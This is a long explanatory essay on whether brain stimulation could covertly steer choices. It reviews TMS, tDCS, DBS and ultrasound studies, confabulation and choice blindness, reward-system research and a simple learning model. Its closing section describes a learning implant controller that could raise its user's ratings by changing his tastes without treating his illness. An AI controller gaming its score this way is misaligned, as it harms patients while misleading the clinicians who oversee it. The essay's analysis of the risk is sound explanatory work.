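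This would be excellent evidence that a device could secretly steer choices, but a later study failed to repeat it. Mark Hallett, one of the original researchers, helped to run that study. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers moved a single coil into position before each pulse, so the volunteers knew where the pulse would come from and could have let this influence their choices. Only 7% of the responses to motor stimulation were fast enough to show the effect. In *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003) placed a coil on each side and fired them in random order, so nobody could anticipate the side.

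In the closest repetition of the original experiment, six volunteers completed 960 trials. They chose the hand opposite the pulse on 45% of real trials and 47% of control trials, in which the coil fired into the air. When they responded in under 200 milliseconds, they chose the opposite hand on 53 of 119 real trials and 62 of 137 control trials, or 45% in both cases. Stronger pulses also had no effect on which hand they chose.

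Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett (2019), in *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex*, then tried a weak, steady current through the scalp. It had no significant effect on hand choice among the ten volunteers whose data they could use. Ten people are too few to rule out a small effect, and the team suggested that changing hand choice would require stimulating areas involved earlier in the decision. Hirayama, Koga and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex*, biased hand choice in 16 people by stimulating the parietal lobes for ten minutes. It seems that current applied to some sites can shift simple choices, but that the best-known evidence that people remain unaware of the shift is unreliable.

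### Why people give false reasons sincerely

Confabulation means giving a false explanation without meaning to deceive, and it can happen without an electrode in the brain. In one famous case, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to control his epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed the patient, known as P.S., a chicken's claw that reached only his left hemisphere and, at the same time, a snowy scene that reached only his right. Asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The snow was the obvious reason for the shovel, but the left hemisphere, which handles most speech, had received no information about it. P.S. explained the choice by saying that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

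Few people have had this operation, and later findings do not fully fit the picture of two isolated hemispheres. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two such patients could report objects anywhere in their field of view, whether they answered in words or with either hand. This casts doubt on the idea that the operation creates two separate minds, but it does not explain away the earlier patient's false account of choosing a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

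In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that something similar happens in everyone. They wrote that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people instead look for a plausible cause, using the same general knowledge of human behaviour that an observer would use. In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and only 12% picked the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

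The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that people may examine the pairs from left to right and keep the last one if nothing better has turned up. A shopper who says that she compared the quality would then be describing her method correctly, without realising that it favours the right-hand pair. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people's explanations to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and people believe that such a cause would have that effect. An implant's current clearly fails the first condition if nobody can feel it.

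Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's knowledge of their own choices more directly in 2005. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many explained their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none.

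The researchers called this choice blindness. The explanations people gave for real and swapped choices differed very little in how certain, detailed or emotional they were. A doctor who listened only for hesitation would therefore have trouble telling a true account from an invented one. Yet most of the people who had missed the swaps said they would have noticed such a trick.

The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory, in a supermarket where Hall and colleagues had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and pick the one they preferred, then secretly switched it for the other. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. But detection depends on how people attend to their choice. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues reported that participants noticed about a third of swapped photographs of faces under ordinary conditions and 80% after an interview that took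 them back, step by step, through the moment of choosing. This suggests that some of the missing information was available all along. Such an interview may help less with an implant. Participants in the face experiment could compare the photograph in their hand with a memory of the choice they had really made, but a device that alters the choice before the person makes it leaves no earlier choice to remember.

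### When patients blame the surgeon

By contrast, the Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the brains of many conscious epilepsy patients from the 1930s onwards, found that they could tell when he had caused a movement. He often asked patients about it after making their hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, and he recalled that they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did." W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*, a textbook account, confirms that such movements surprised the patients because they were involuntary. By 1975 Penfield had come to doubt that brain activity could fully explain the mind, partly because his electrode had never made anyone decide or believe something. In a 2020 interview on Mind Matters, a site sympathetic to that conclusion, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor emphasises that the patients always knew Penfield had caused the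 movement.

Although Penfield's observation is good evidence about the motor cortex, it is poor evidence that people can always identify the effects of stimulation. His patients had every clue they needed, because they were awake on an operating table, had an electrode on the brain and had just seen a hand jump for no apparent reason. The later patients who wanted to lick their lips or roll their tongue also weaken his argument that stimulation cannot affect the will, although a passing urge to move is very different from a decision or a belief.

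Even Penfield's patients could be wrong about how he had produced an effect. When he stimulated an area near the auditory cortex, one patient heard a Beethoven symphony so clearly that they accused him of secretly turning on a radio. The patient was right that the music came from outside their own mind and that Penfield was responsible, but mistook the brain stimulation for a radio. At some sites on the temporal lobe, stimulation made the whole situation suddenly seem familiar, absurd or frightening, and a feeling like that has no obvious source, unlike a sudden hand movement.

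Three features of an effect seem to help people recognise that it has an outside cause. If it is sudden, they can connect it with something that happened at the same moment, such as a click or a remark by the surgeon. If it is a simple bodily event such as a twitch, they can notice that they did not intend it. If it is out of place, no ordinary explanation comes to mind.

But AK's laughter was sudden and bodily, and she still got its cause wrong. The most important factors may therefore be whether the effect is out of place and whether it conflicts with what the person is trying to do. Laughter in a room full of people has many possible causes, while a fist that closes against one's will has very few. One of Delgado's cats repeatedly jerked its head back when a weak current turned it slowly to one side, which suggests that even an animal can notice and resist a movement that conflicts with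 its own.

A device that acts on motivation over weeks would offer none of these clues. If Sarah, the depression patient with the implant, goes out to the garden, she can explain it by the weather, the state of the roses or feeling better. All of these could be true even if she would not have gone without the current. A hypothetical controller that made shopping or talking to a particular person slightly more rewarding would be just as hard to spot, because people already have reasons to do these things. This is an extrapolation, because stimulation in the surgical cases lasted seconds and nobody has run the same kind of test on a gradual change in motivation. But it follows from the conditions Nisbett and Wilson set out, since the person could not perceive the real cause and would have several more plausible ones to choose from.

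The statement "I did it because I wanted to" is weak evidence that a device was inactive. A person whose desire the device had strengthened would say the same thing as a person with a normal desire, and both would be truthfully reporting what they felt.

### Thoughts that seem to come from a machine

People also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own thoughts to outside control. In a 2016 study, *Simulated thought insertion*, Jay Olson and colleagues produced a mild version of this in healthy volunteers, who lay in a fake brain scanner and silently chose numbers. The researchers told them that the machine would read the number from their brain in one condition and insert a number into their mind in the other. The machine did neither, but the researchers used a conjuring trick to make it appear to identify the chosen numbers.

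The volunteers made the same kind of free choice in both conditions, but they reported less control over it when they thought the machine was influencing them. Some described an outside force or an unknown source that seemed to guide them to a number. An impressive machine, a false explanation and a convincing demonstration produced these experiences, although the volunteers had no illness that would explain them and no current was reaching their brains.

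What people were told may explain why Olson's result differs from the findings in epilepsy patients, who rarely made false reports during sham stimulation. Those patients were asked whether they noticed any change, and nobody tried to persuade them that there would be one. Olson's volunteers were told what the machine was doing and saw apparent proof that it worked. Many people with a real implant have also been told by a doctor that the device will change how they feel, and they may have read that software decides when it acts.

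The experiment is only a limited model of mental illness. The volunteers described a change in their sense of control for a few minutes, while a person with a delusion of control, a recognised symptom of schizophrenia, is convinced that someone or something else is producing their movements, feelings or thoughts. When the delusion involves a machine, it tends to reflect the technology of the time. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was manipulating him with an "air loom" that worked by magnetic rays and gases. A century later, the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk wrote about patients who felt controlled by an electrical "influencing machine".

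These beliefs began to include brain implants almost as soon as newspapers wrote about the devices. Horgan recounts that in the early 1970s strangers began to accuse Delgado of secretly implanting devices in their brains. One woman sued him and Yale for a million dollars, although he had never met her. Delgado did put radio-controlled electrodes in other people's brains, so the kind of device she described existed, but she didn't have one.

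One explanation of these delusions relies on the same kind of comparison that Fornia and colleagues proposed for the premotor cortex. When someone starts a movement, the brain predicts how it will feel, and this prediction normally reduces the sensation, which is why it is hard to tickle yourself. If the prediction fails, one's own movement may feel as if someone else had caused it. In 2000 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found some support for this. Patients with hallucinations or experiences of outside control felt their own touch about as strongly as the experimenter's, while other patients and healthy people felt their own touch less. The theory works better for movements than for thoughts, because it is unclear what sensation the brain would predict when someone merely thinks of a number. It also does not explain why a person would attribute the strange feeling to an implant rather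 than to something simpler.

### How much a complaint of control proves

A sincere report of being controlled is therefore weak evidence too. Some people feel controlled when no device is acting on them, so some reports are false. Many people whom a device was steering might also never complain, because the effect would feel like their own wish, which would reduce the number of true reports.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people with a properly working implant would at some point say that it was controlling their thoughts, and that 5% of people with a covertly manipulative one would say so. The complaint would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which is only weak evidence of manipulation, and manipulation is rare to begin with. If the manipulative device worked so smoothly that only 1% of its users complained, the ratio would be 0.5, and a complaint would be evidence that the device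 was working properly. Nobody knows the real percentages.

A complaint can be much more informative if it includes details that can be checked. "The implant is putting thoughts in my head" could describe a delusion, an effect of suggestion or a real fault. But if a person says "I have felt a rush of excitement at ten past nine on each of the last six evenings, always while looking at the same website", a technician can compare those times with a record of when the device fired. If they match, the ratio could be very high. The person doesn't have to be right about the mechanism, just as Penfield's patient was wrong about the radio but right that the music had an outside cause.

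A true complaint of control may go uninvestigated because it can sound exactly like a symptom. Once a doctor has treated it as one, the patient's insistence may seem to confirm the diagnosis. Psychologists call this the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general. During the Watergate scandal, she said that White House officials were involved in illegal acts and that a guard had held her in a hotel room and had her sedated. Officials portrayed her as unstable, but much of what she said later proved to be true.

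An implant user with a true complaint would have an even harder case to make. Many such users already have a psychiatric diagnosis, which gives others a reason to doubt them. Their doctors might increase a drug dose or change the stimulation settings to relieve the supposed delusion, and changing the settings could also remove the evidence. Patients who foresee this reaction may say nothing. But unlike the woman who sued Delgado, they do have a device in their brain that can affect how they feel. A doctor can examine the device without first deciding whether the patient is right. Psychosis and a faulty implant can also occur together, so a diagnosis of one doesn't rule out the other.

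## What stimulating the reward system does

A device could change what a person chooses by acting on the circuits that make things worth pursuing, without moving a limb or planting a thought. The first evidence that electric current can do this came from a rat in the early 1950s. The psychologist James Olds put an electrode in its brain, let it walk around an open space, and pressed a button to give it brief shocks. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The septal area lies near the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front of the brain.

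*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an experiment in which a rat in a small box could step on a pedal to send up to half a second of current into its brain. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it was in the way when they looked out of the only opening, and then about five times an hour or less. When the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and at the best sites 5,000 to 7,000 times. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rewarding sites were easy to find. Rats worked to switch on 36 of 76 electrodes scattered through the middle and front of the brain, and avoided only 11.

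The rats' frantic pressing in a cramped box might have been only a compulsion, so Olds also made them travel to the pedal. Hungry rats learned a maze almost as fast for brain stimulation as others did for food. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, even though they had received no stimulation since the day before. The stimulation had evidently left a memory that guided them after it stopped. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain to reach the brain stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did to reach food.

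These experiments show that an animal will seek the current, and will learn and suffer to get it, but they don't show whether the animal enjoys it.

### Patients with a button

People can be asked what the stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave patients control of their own electrodes in the 1960s and early 1970s. The most famous was a 24-year-old man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and chronic suicidal depression. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes an attempt to change his sexual orientation.

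B-19 was in police custody when he agreed, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy* reports that the researchers hired a 21-year-old sex worker for him. Homosexuality is not an illness, and a man in custody cannot easily refuse. Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*. The abuse also weakens the evidence, because the only detailed account of what B-19 felt comes from people who had power over him and wanted a particular result. A later review casts doubt on Heath's claim that B-19 remained heterosexual.

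In three sessions B-19 pressed the button 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested when the researchers took it away. Moan and Heath wrote that he reported pleasure and euphoria, and that they could see both in his behaviour. Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, who study the brain mechanisms of pleasure, interpreted the case differently in 2008. According to another Scientific American article, they saw a man who pressed compulsively and felt a desire for sex, but who never reached orgasm from the current alone and never expressed real contentment. We can't tell from the number of presses which interpretation is right, because a strong urge to press again would lead to many presses whether or not he felt pleasure.

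Heath's 1963 paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that people will stimulate some sites at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. A passage from Delgado's book in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks. It counted how often he stimulated each of several sites. He used the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach one and often felt impatient and anxious.

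Surgeons placed an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to treat chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that the current also gave her erotic sensations and that she began to use it compulsively. According to the paper's description, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged others to limit her access, then soon demanded the stimulator back. Over two years, the habit became associated with anxiety attacks and almost complete inactivity.

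She knew what was happening to her. The stimulation conflicted with things she cared about, and the dial, her sore finger and her family were all reminders of its effect. But knowing the cause did not enable her to resist it, so detecting an effect and resisting it are separate abilities.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge has argued for decades that the early "pleasure electrodes" may have produced little pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he distinguishes wanting, a reward's pull on behaviour, from liking, the pleasure of having it. He had not expected to find a difference, since in the 1980s he believed, like most of his colleagues, that the chemical messenger dopamine produced pleasure in the reward system.

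To test this, Berridge needed a way to measure pleasure in animals, which cannot describe it. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Rats do much the same. When Berridge's group removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains, the animals stopped trying to eat, but their faces still showed a normal response to sugar placed in their mouths. When the group stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats ate eagerly but showed no extra signs of liking the food.

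Human studies later gave similar results. Drugs that block dopamine reduced people's desire for more food, cocaine or heroin without reducing how pleasant they said these were. The drug L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, did not raise pleasure ratings. Under some conditions, people addicted to cocaine have worked for doses too weak to give them any feeling they could report, and chose them over salt water. This last finding matters most for detection because something they could not feel guided their choices.

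Berridge reports that 15% or more of Parkinson's patients on certain drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling, shopping or sex. They do not seem to enjoy these activities more than before. The compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

Anatomy may explain why wanting is easier to produce than liking. In rats, each site where a drug can increase liking is about a cubic millimetre, and Berridge expects the sites to be about a cubic centimetre in people. They respond to opioids and some other messengers, but never to dopamine. They also have to act together, so if researchers stimulate one and suppress another, the extra liking disappears, though the extra wanting may remain. The circuits for wanting are larger and sturdier. An electrode somewhere in the reward system is therefore more likely to make a person pursue something than enjoy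 it, although nobody has mapped the pleasure sites in people well enough to calculate the odds.

What the person pursues depends on what is around them. The same electrode could make a rat eat, drink or mate. When doctors first switched on a stimulator in one man's nucleus accumbens, he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He went the next day, though a man with no electrode might have had the same idea. A woman with an electrode in another region, the subthalamic nucleus, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people.

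The timing of a person's urges can also mislead them about the cause. When Berridge's group injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens of rats, dopamine stayed high for an hour, but the rats' efforts to get a reward rose when a signal for it appeared and faded within about a minute after the signal disappeared. If continuous brain stimulation works the same way, a person's urges would coincide with cues such as shop windows and phone alerts. Comparing the urges with the times when the device fired could then show no match, even though the device had strengthened every urge.

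Stimulation can even make an animal want something painful. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used light to excite neurons in the central amygdala of rats whenever the animals encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. Rats normally learn to avoid such a rod, but these rats returned to it and shocked themselves repeatedly. Olds's rats had endured pain to reach a reward at the other end of the box, whereas these rats pursued the painful object itself. Other rats in the same project received the stimulation together with sugar or cocaine and pursued only that. What the rats wanted depended on what the researchers had paired with the stimulation.

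### Reports of real pleasure

Stimulation can still feel good. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, Lai, Langevin and colleagues (2020) tested two combat veterans with amygdala implants for post-traumatic stress disorder. The team raised the voltage in steps without telling the men the setting, and the men described what they felt. At 3 volts, one laughed and said he "could do this all day". At 2 volts, the other felt euphoric, and during the tests he said he wanted to feel like that all the time.

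Older reports also describe pleasant feelings from brain stimulation. Mancini (1986) quotes the Norwegian physician Carl Sem-Jacobsen, who produced "comfort, relaxation, joy, and intense satisfaction" by stimulating sites low in the frontal lobe. The five patients who felt mirth when doctors stimulated their cingulate cortex are further evidence of this effect.

These cases limit Berridge's argument but don't overturn it. He claims that dopamine and the large circuits around it produce wanting, and that a separate, smaller network produces pleasure. The patients who felt happy had electrodes in various places, and current excites every kind of neuron nearby, so some of it may have reached the pleasure network. Two veterans and a few old quotations are too little evidence to tell how often this happens. They do show that a device can produce pleasure, and not only the joyless craving that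 a thoughtful person might learn to recognise.

The euphoria from stimulating the amygdala was also conspicuous. The first veteran felt himself float over his childhood home and saw a woman showing him her ceramics, while remaining aware of the hospital room. He couldn't stop smiling and wondered aloud whether someone was probing his brain. The effects generally began and ended with the current, and at 4 to 5 volts they turned mostly into fear, pain or anger. A controller that used strong pleasure to win its user's approval would risk being detected.

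### Three kinds of influence and their traces

In *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) treat learning as a component of reward separate from wanting and liking. A device could affect any of the three, and its effect on each would leave different evidence.

| What the device changes | What the person may notice | What an observer may find |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure now | a lift in feeling, perhaps starting and stopping suddenly | smiles, laughter and higher mood ratings while the current is on |
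| Desire for a thing | an urge or a new interest, with an object that seems to explain it | more time, effort or money spent on the object, without more enjoyment of it |
| Learning from outcomes | probably nothing at the time, and later a preference that seems to come from experience | choices that follow recent rewards more closely, and a preference that outlasts the current |

One burst of current may well do all three. The distinction still matters when checking a device, because the usual questions are about pleasure. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues point out that the Snaith-Hamilton scale, a standard questionnaire on the loss of pleasure, covers only whether people would enjoy things such as a favourite television programme. A patient who wanted things twice as much but enjoyed them no more than before could give the same answers. Newer questionnaires measure wanting and liking separately.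 A large gap between the two would be a reason to investigate further, though people with addictions show the same gap without an implant.

Even a questionnaire on wanting relies on what people can observe about themselves, and behaviour can reveal an influence that they cannot report. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The volunteers' ratings of their own mood did not change. But those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, than those shown neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

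### How a small bonus becomes a preference

Learning is the least visible of these influences, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a person keeps a running estimate, Q, of how good an option is. Each time they choose it, they receive some reward, r, and correct the estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the error goes into the new estimate. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens carry a signal much like the prediction error, which is one reason to think stimulation there could distort that signal.

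Suppose two cafés, A and B, are equally good. Each visit is worth 0.5, and the person's estimates are correct. A device then starts adding 0.2 to the reward signal on every visit to A. The next visit produces a signal of 0.7 and an error of 0.2, so with α at 0.1 the estimate for A rises to 0.52. Each further visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After n visits the estimate is 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.63 after ten visits and 0.68 after twenty. It approaches 0.7, while the estimate for B stays at 0.5.

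People do not always choose the option with the higher estimate, so the model needs a rule that turns the difference into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

β sets how steep the rule is. If it is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take whichever option seems better. With β at 5 and equal estimates, the person has a 50% chance of choosing A. One boosted visit raises this to 52.5%, and ten raise it to 66%. In the long run the exponent is −5 × 0.2 = −1, so the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

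The person would find café A better. Q is a summary of their experience, and it does not separate the coffee's contribution to each reward from the device's. If they feel the extra 0.2, visits to A really are more pleasant, but if it acts only as a teaching signal, they may be drawn to A without enjoying it more. They still go to B on about one visit in four, so the choice feels free, and they would have to count many visits to distinguish going to A 73% of the time from an ordinary run of liking one place.

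The loss could be equally hard to notice. Suppose B is the better café, worth 0.6 a visit. Without the device, the person would choose B about 62% of the time. With the device adding 0.2 to A, they choose A about 62% of the time. The average value of a visit, not counting the bonus, falls from about 0.56 to 0.54. This drop of around 4% would be smaller than the usual variation between one cup of coffee and the next.

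A device can bias a person's choices without adding any reward, by making them learn more from successes than from failures. Suppose each visit to a café is equally likely to be a success (1) or a failure (0), and the person learns from both at a rate of 0.2. Their estimate of the café's value stays around 0.5. If stimulation raises the learning rate for successes to 0.3 and leaves the rate for failures unchanged, the estimate settles around 0.6, where the upward and downward corrections balance. If this happened only at café A, they would again choose A about 62% of the time.

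Switching the device off would not restore the old preference at once. The estimate for A falls only when the person goes there again and gets the ordinary reward, and each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and that reward. Someone who compared a day with stimulation and a day without could find that they liked A equally on both and wrongly conclude that the device had not affected their preference.

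### Eighty seconds of ultrasound

Real people are more complicated than this model. But in *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) changed how healthy people learn from reward and analysed the results with the same equations. They tested 26 adults aged 20 to 65, each on three days at least a week apart. On one day, participants received 80 seconds of focused ultrasound to the left nucleus accumbens. On another, they received it to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is also involved in decisions. The remaining session was a sham, with a recorded sound in place of the ultrasound. The order varied between participants.

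Afterwards they lay in a brain scanner and played a game for about an hour. In each round, the participant saw two of three abstract symbols and picked one. The result was either a tick, which counted towards a small cash bonus, or a cross. One symbol gave a tick 70% of the time and the other two 30%. After every 25 rounds, a different symbol became the most likely to give a tick, without warning, so the participants had to keep learning.

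Rewards influenced whether people stayed with the same choice more strongly after ultrasound to the accumbens than after the sham (d = 0.53). This d, which is unrelated to the d′ for detection, is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that about 70% of people shifted in that direction. The influence of rewards was also stronger than after ultrasound to the cingulate (d = 0.69). In the model, the learning rate after rewards rose (d = 0.59), while the rate after failures stayed the same. Someone who learns this way would give good days too much weight. In the scans, activity in the accumbens also followed the expected reward more closely.

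Stronger learning from reward helped participants choose the good symbol more often towards the end of each 25-round stretch, although the researchers looked for this only in the parts of the session where they had already found the clearest effect. Stronger learning also led to mistakes. Sometimes both symbols were poor and the participant won by luck. It made sense to disregard that win once the good symbol was available again, but after accumbens ultrasound participants tended to repeat the lucky choice (p = 0.003). They showed no significant tendency to do so after the sham or after cingulate ultrasound.

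At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants whether the sessions had felt different. Participants could not tell them apart and had not suspected that one was a sham. Reports of side effects did not differ either. Yet a device outside the skull had acted on their reward system for less than a minute and a half and altered their decisions for much of the following hour. They were choosing between meaningless symbols, so they had no settled tastes to compare their choices with. But a single question after several weeks is a much weaker test than the repeated real and sham trials in the amygdala experiments, and it can't give a value of d′. Some participants might have learned to tell the sessions apart if the researchers had asked them each time.

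There are other reasons for caution. The experimenters knew which session was which. They stimulated only the left side, at a fixed output that reached the brain with different strength in different people. The paper reports p = 0.011 for the main comparison with the sham and labels it as corrected for multiple tests, but that is the uncorrected value. Correcting for three comparisons raises it to about 0.03, which is still significant but weaker evidence.

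The team also tested three women who had DBS electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for severe anorexia. Each played the game with the device on and off, and neither she nor the assessor knew whether it was on. Stimulation affected the same kind of behaviour as the ultrasound, but in the opposite direction. With the current on, rewards had less influence on the next choice, and the women picked the good symbol less often. With it off, they were more sensitive to reward than the healthy volunteers. Yaakub and colleagues suggest that their ultrasound excites the region while fast electric pulses in effect suppress it, but the difference could also come from the illness, and three patients are too few to tell. Someone trying to verify a device therefore can't work out, just from knowing that it acts on the nucleus accumbens, whether to look for too much interest in rewards or too little.

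Stimulating other targets changes learning in other ways. Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, gave 29 people ultrasound to the cingulate or the anterior insula. People normally give their own actions too much credit for a reward and blame their inaction too little for a punishment. Ultrasound to the insula weakened this habit. Ultrasound to the cingulate made people more likely to repeat a response because a reward was possible, whatever the result had been. A few participants reported mild or moderate anxiety, sleepiness or trouble concentrating after stimulation, but only one, who had a vision problem, thought the ultrasound might be responsible. The others may have been right not to suspect it, since one person was also sleepy after the sham.

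### A sudden taste for Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a man in Amsterdam who lived with an altered preference for years, far longer than the hour-long sessions of the ultrasound experiment. He had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of his brain in December 2006. Within six months, with behavioural therapy as well, his symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild. He felt so confident that he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

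Music had never meant much to him, though for decades he had listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs, listened to almost nothing else for years, and never tired of it. He paced the room to the songs and felt like the hero of a film. He could explain in detail why he liked them, citing the fast rhythm and the low, raw voice, which was fuller in the recordings of the 1970s and 1980s.

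Whenever the batteries ran down or the stimulators went off by accident, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites.

This is far better evidence that the stimulation caused Mr. B. to like the songs than the reasons he gave, which any fan might give. But it comes from only one patient, and nobody switched the device on and off without his knowledge or counted how often the change occurred. The current may also have affected his taste in music only indirectly. It had relieved his anxiety and made him bolder, and the songs suited that boldness. If his confidence faded as the battery ran down, his liking for the songs might have faded too.

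His liking for Johnny Cash vanished as soon as the current stopped, and his old taste in music returned intact after years of neglect. Under the learning model, a preference built up over years would have faded only gradually, as he played the songs without stimulation and found them less rewarding. The current seems to have maintained the music's appeal from moment to moment, rather than teaching him a lasting liking for it. Nothing in the device's settings referred to Cash, just as nothing in the other man's had referred to Cologne; he came to Cash through a radio programme.

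Mr. B. did connect his new taste in music with the implant, telling his doctors, "It seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS." He knew he had an implant, the new taste was out of character, and he had seen several times what he was like without stimulation when the battery ran down. If the battery had never run down, he would have had only the voice and the rhythm to explain why he had become a fan.

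## How a learning controller could come to please its user instead of helping

Mr. B.'s new love of Johnny Cash was an unintended side effect of his stimulator. It had no influence on the current, because his doctors chose the settings. Suppose that software had instead adjusted the current every day and kept any change that led him to report a better day. A setting that made "Ring of Fire" more thrilling would have improved his reports. The software would have kept that setting even if it did nothing for his obsessive-compulsive disorder, and even though nobody had programmed the software to change his taste in music.

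### How the loop works

A learning controller repeats the same cycle, sometimes every few seconds. It takes in signals such as brain activity, movements recorded by a wristwatch, or ratings the person enters. It converts them into a score and chooses the next stimulation to raise that score. The stimulation changes the brain that produces the signals for the next score. Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries different actions and shifts towards those that led to higher scores.

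The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the benefit people want. Proxies cause trouble in many fields, but an implant that learns from its user's ratings has a special problem, because the current acts on the same brain that produces the ratings. The implant can therefore raise the ratings without helping the user, just as a thermostat with its thermometer mounted on the heater can show the right temperature while the room stays cold.

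An early closed-loop device shows how a score can improve without the animal getting better. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) describes a device that Delgado built for a monkey. Whenever it detected a spindle (a brief burst of rhythmic activity) in the monkey's amygdala, it stimulated a part of the brainstem where current acts as a punishment. After six days, the spindles had fallen to 1% of their normal level, and the monkey had become quiet and withdrawn. Delgado's device followed a fixed rule, so only the monkey's brain was learning, whereas in the newer systems the software learns as well.

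### What real and proposed controllers optimise

The best-documented learning controllers in people treat Parkinson's disease. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested one on four patients at Duke University. Every two seconds, the software set the strength of the current based on the last 20 seconds of beta activity, a brain rhythm of 13 to 35 cycles a second that tends to be strong when the disease is poorly controlled. The current could range from zero to the level the patient's clinicians had chosen for constant stimulation.

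At each step, the controller lost 1 point if beta activity was above a threshold, and up to 0.3 points in proportion to the current it used. It therefore scored −0.3 if it kept beta activity low with full current, and −1 if it used no current and beta activity was high. The best possible score, zero, required low beta activity with no current. The trained controllers used 20% to 55% less energy than constant stimulation, and most comparisons of symptoms found no significant difference.

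The patients also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10 at the end of each session. The team left this rating out of the training score because it came only once every 5 to 20 minutes. But they used it, along with tremor and how fast patients could open and close a hand, to rank controllers for testing at the next monthly visit. With the weights used for three patients, one extra point of satisfaction counted at least as much as keeping beta activity below the threshold for ten more steps.

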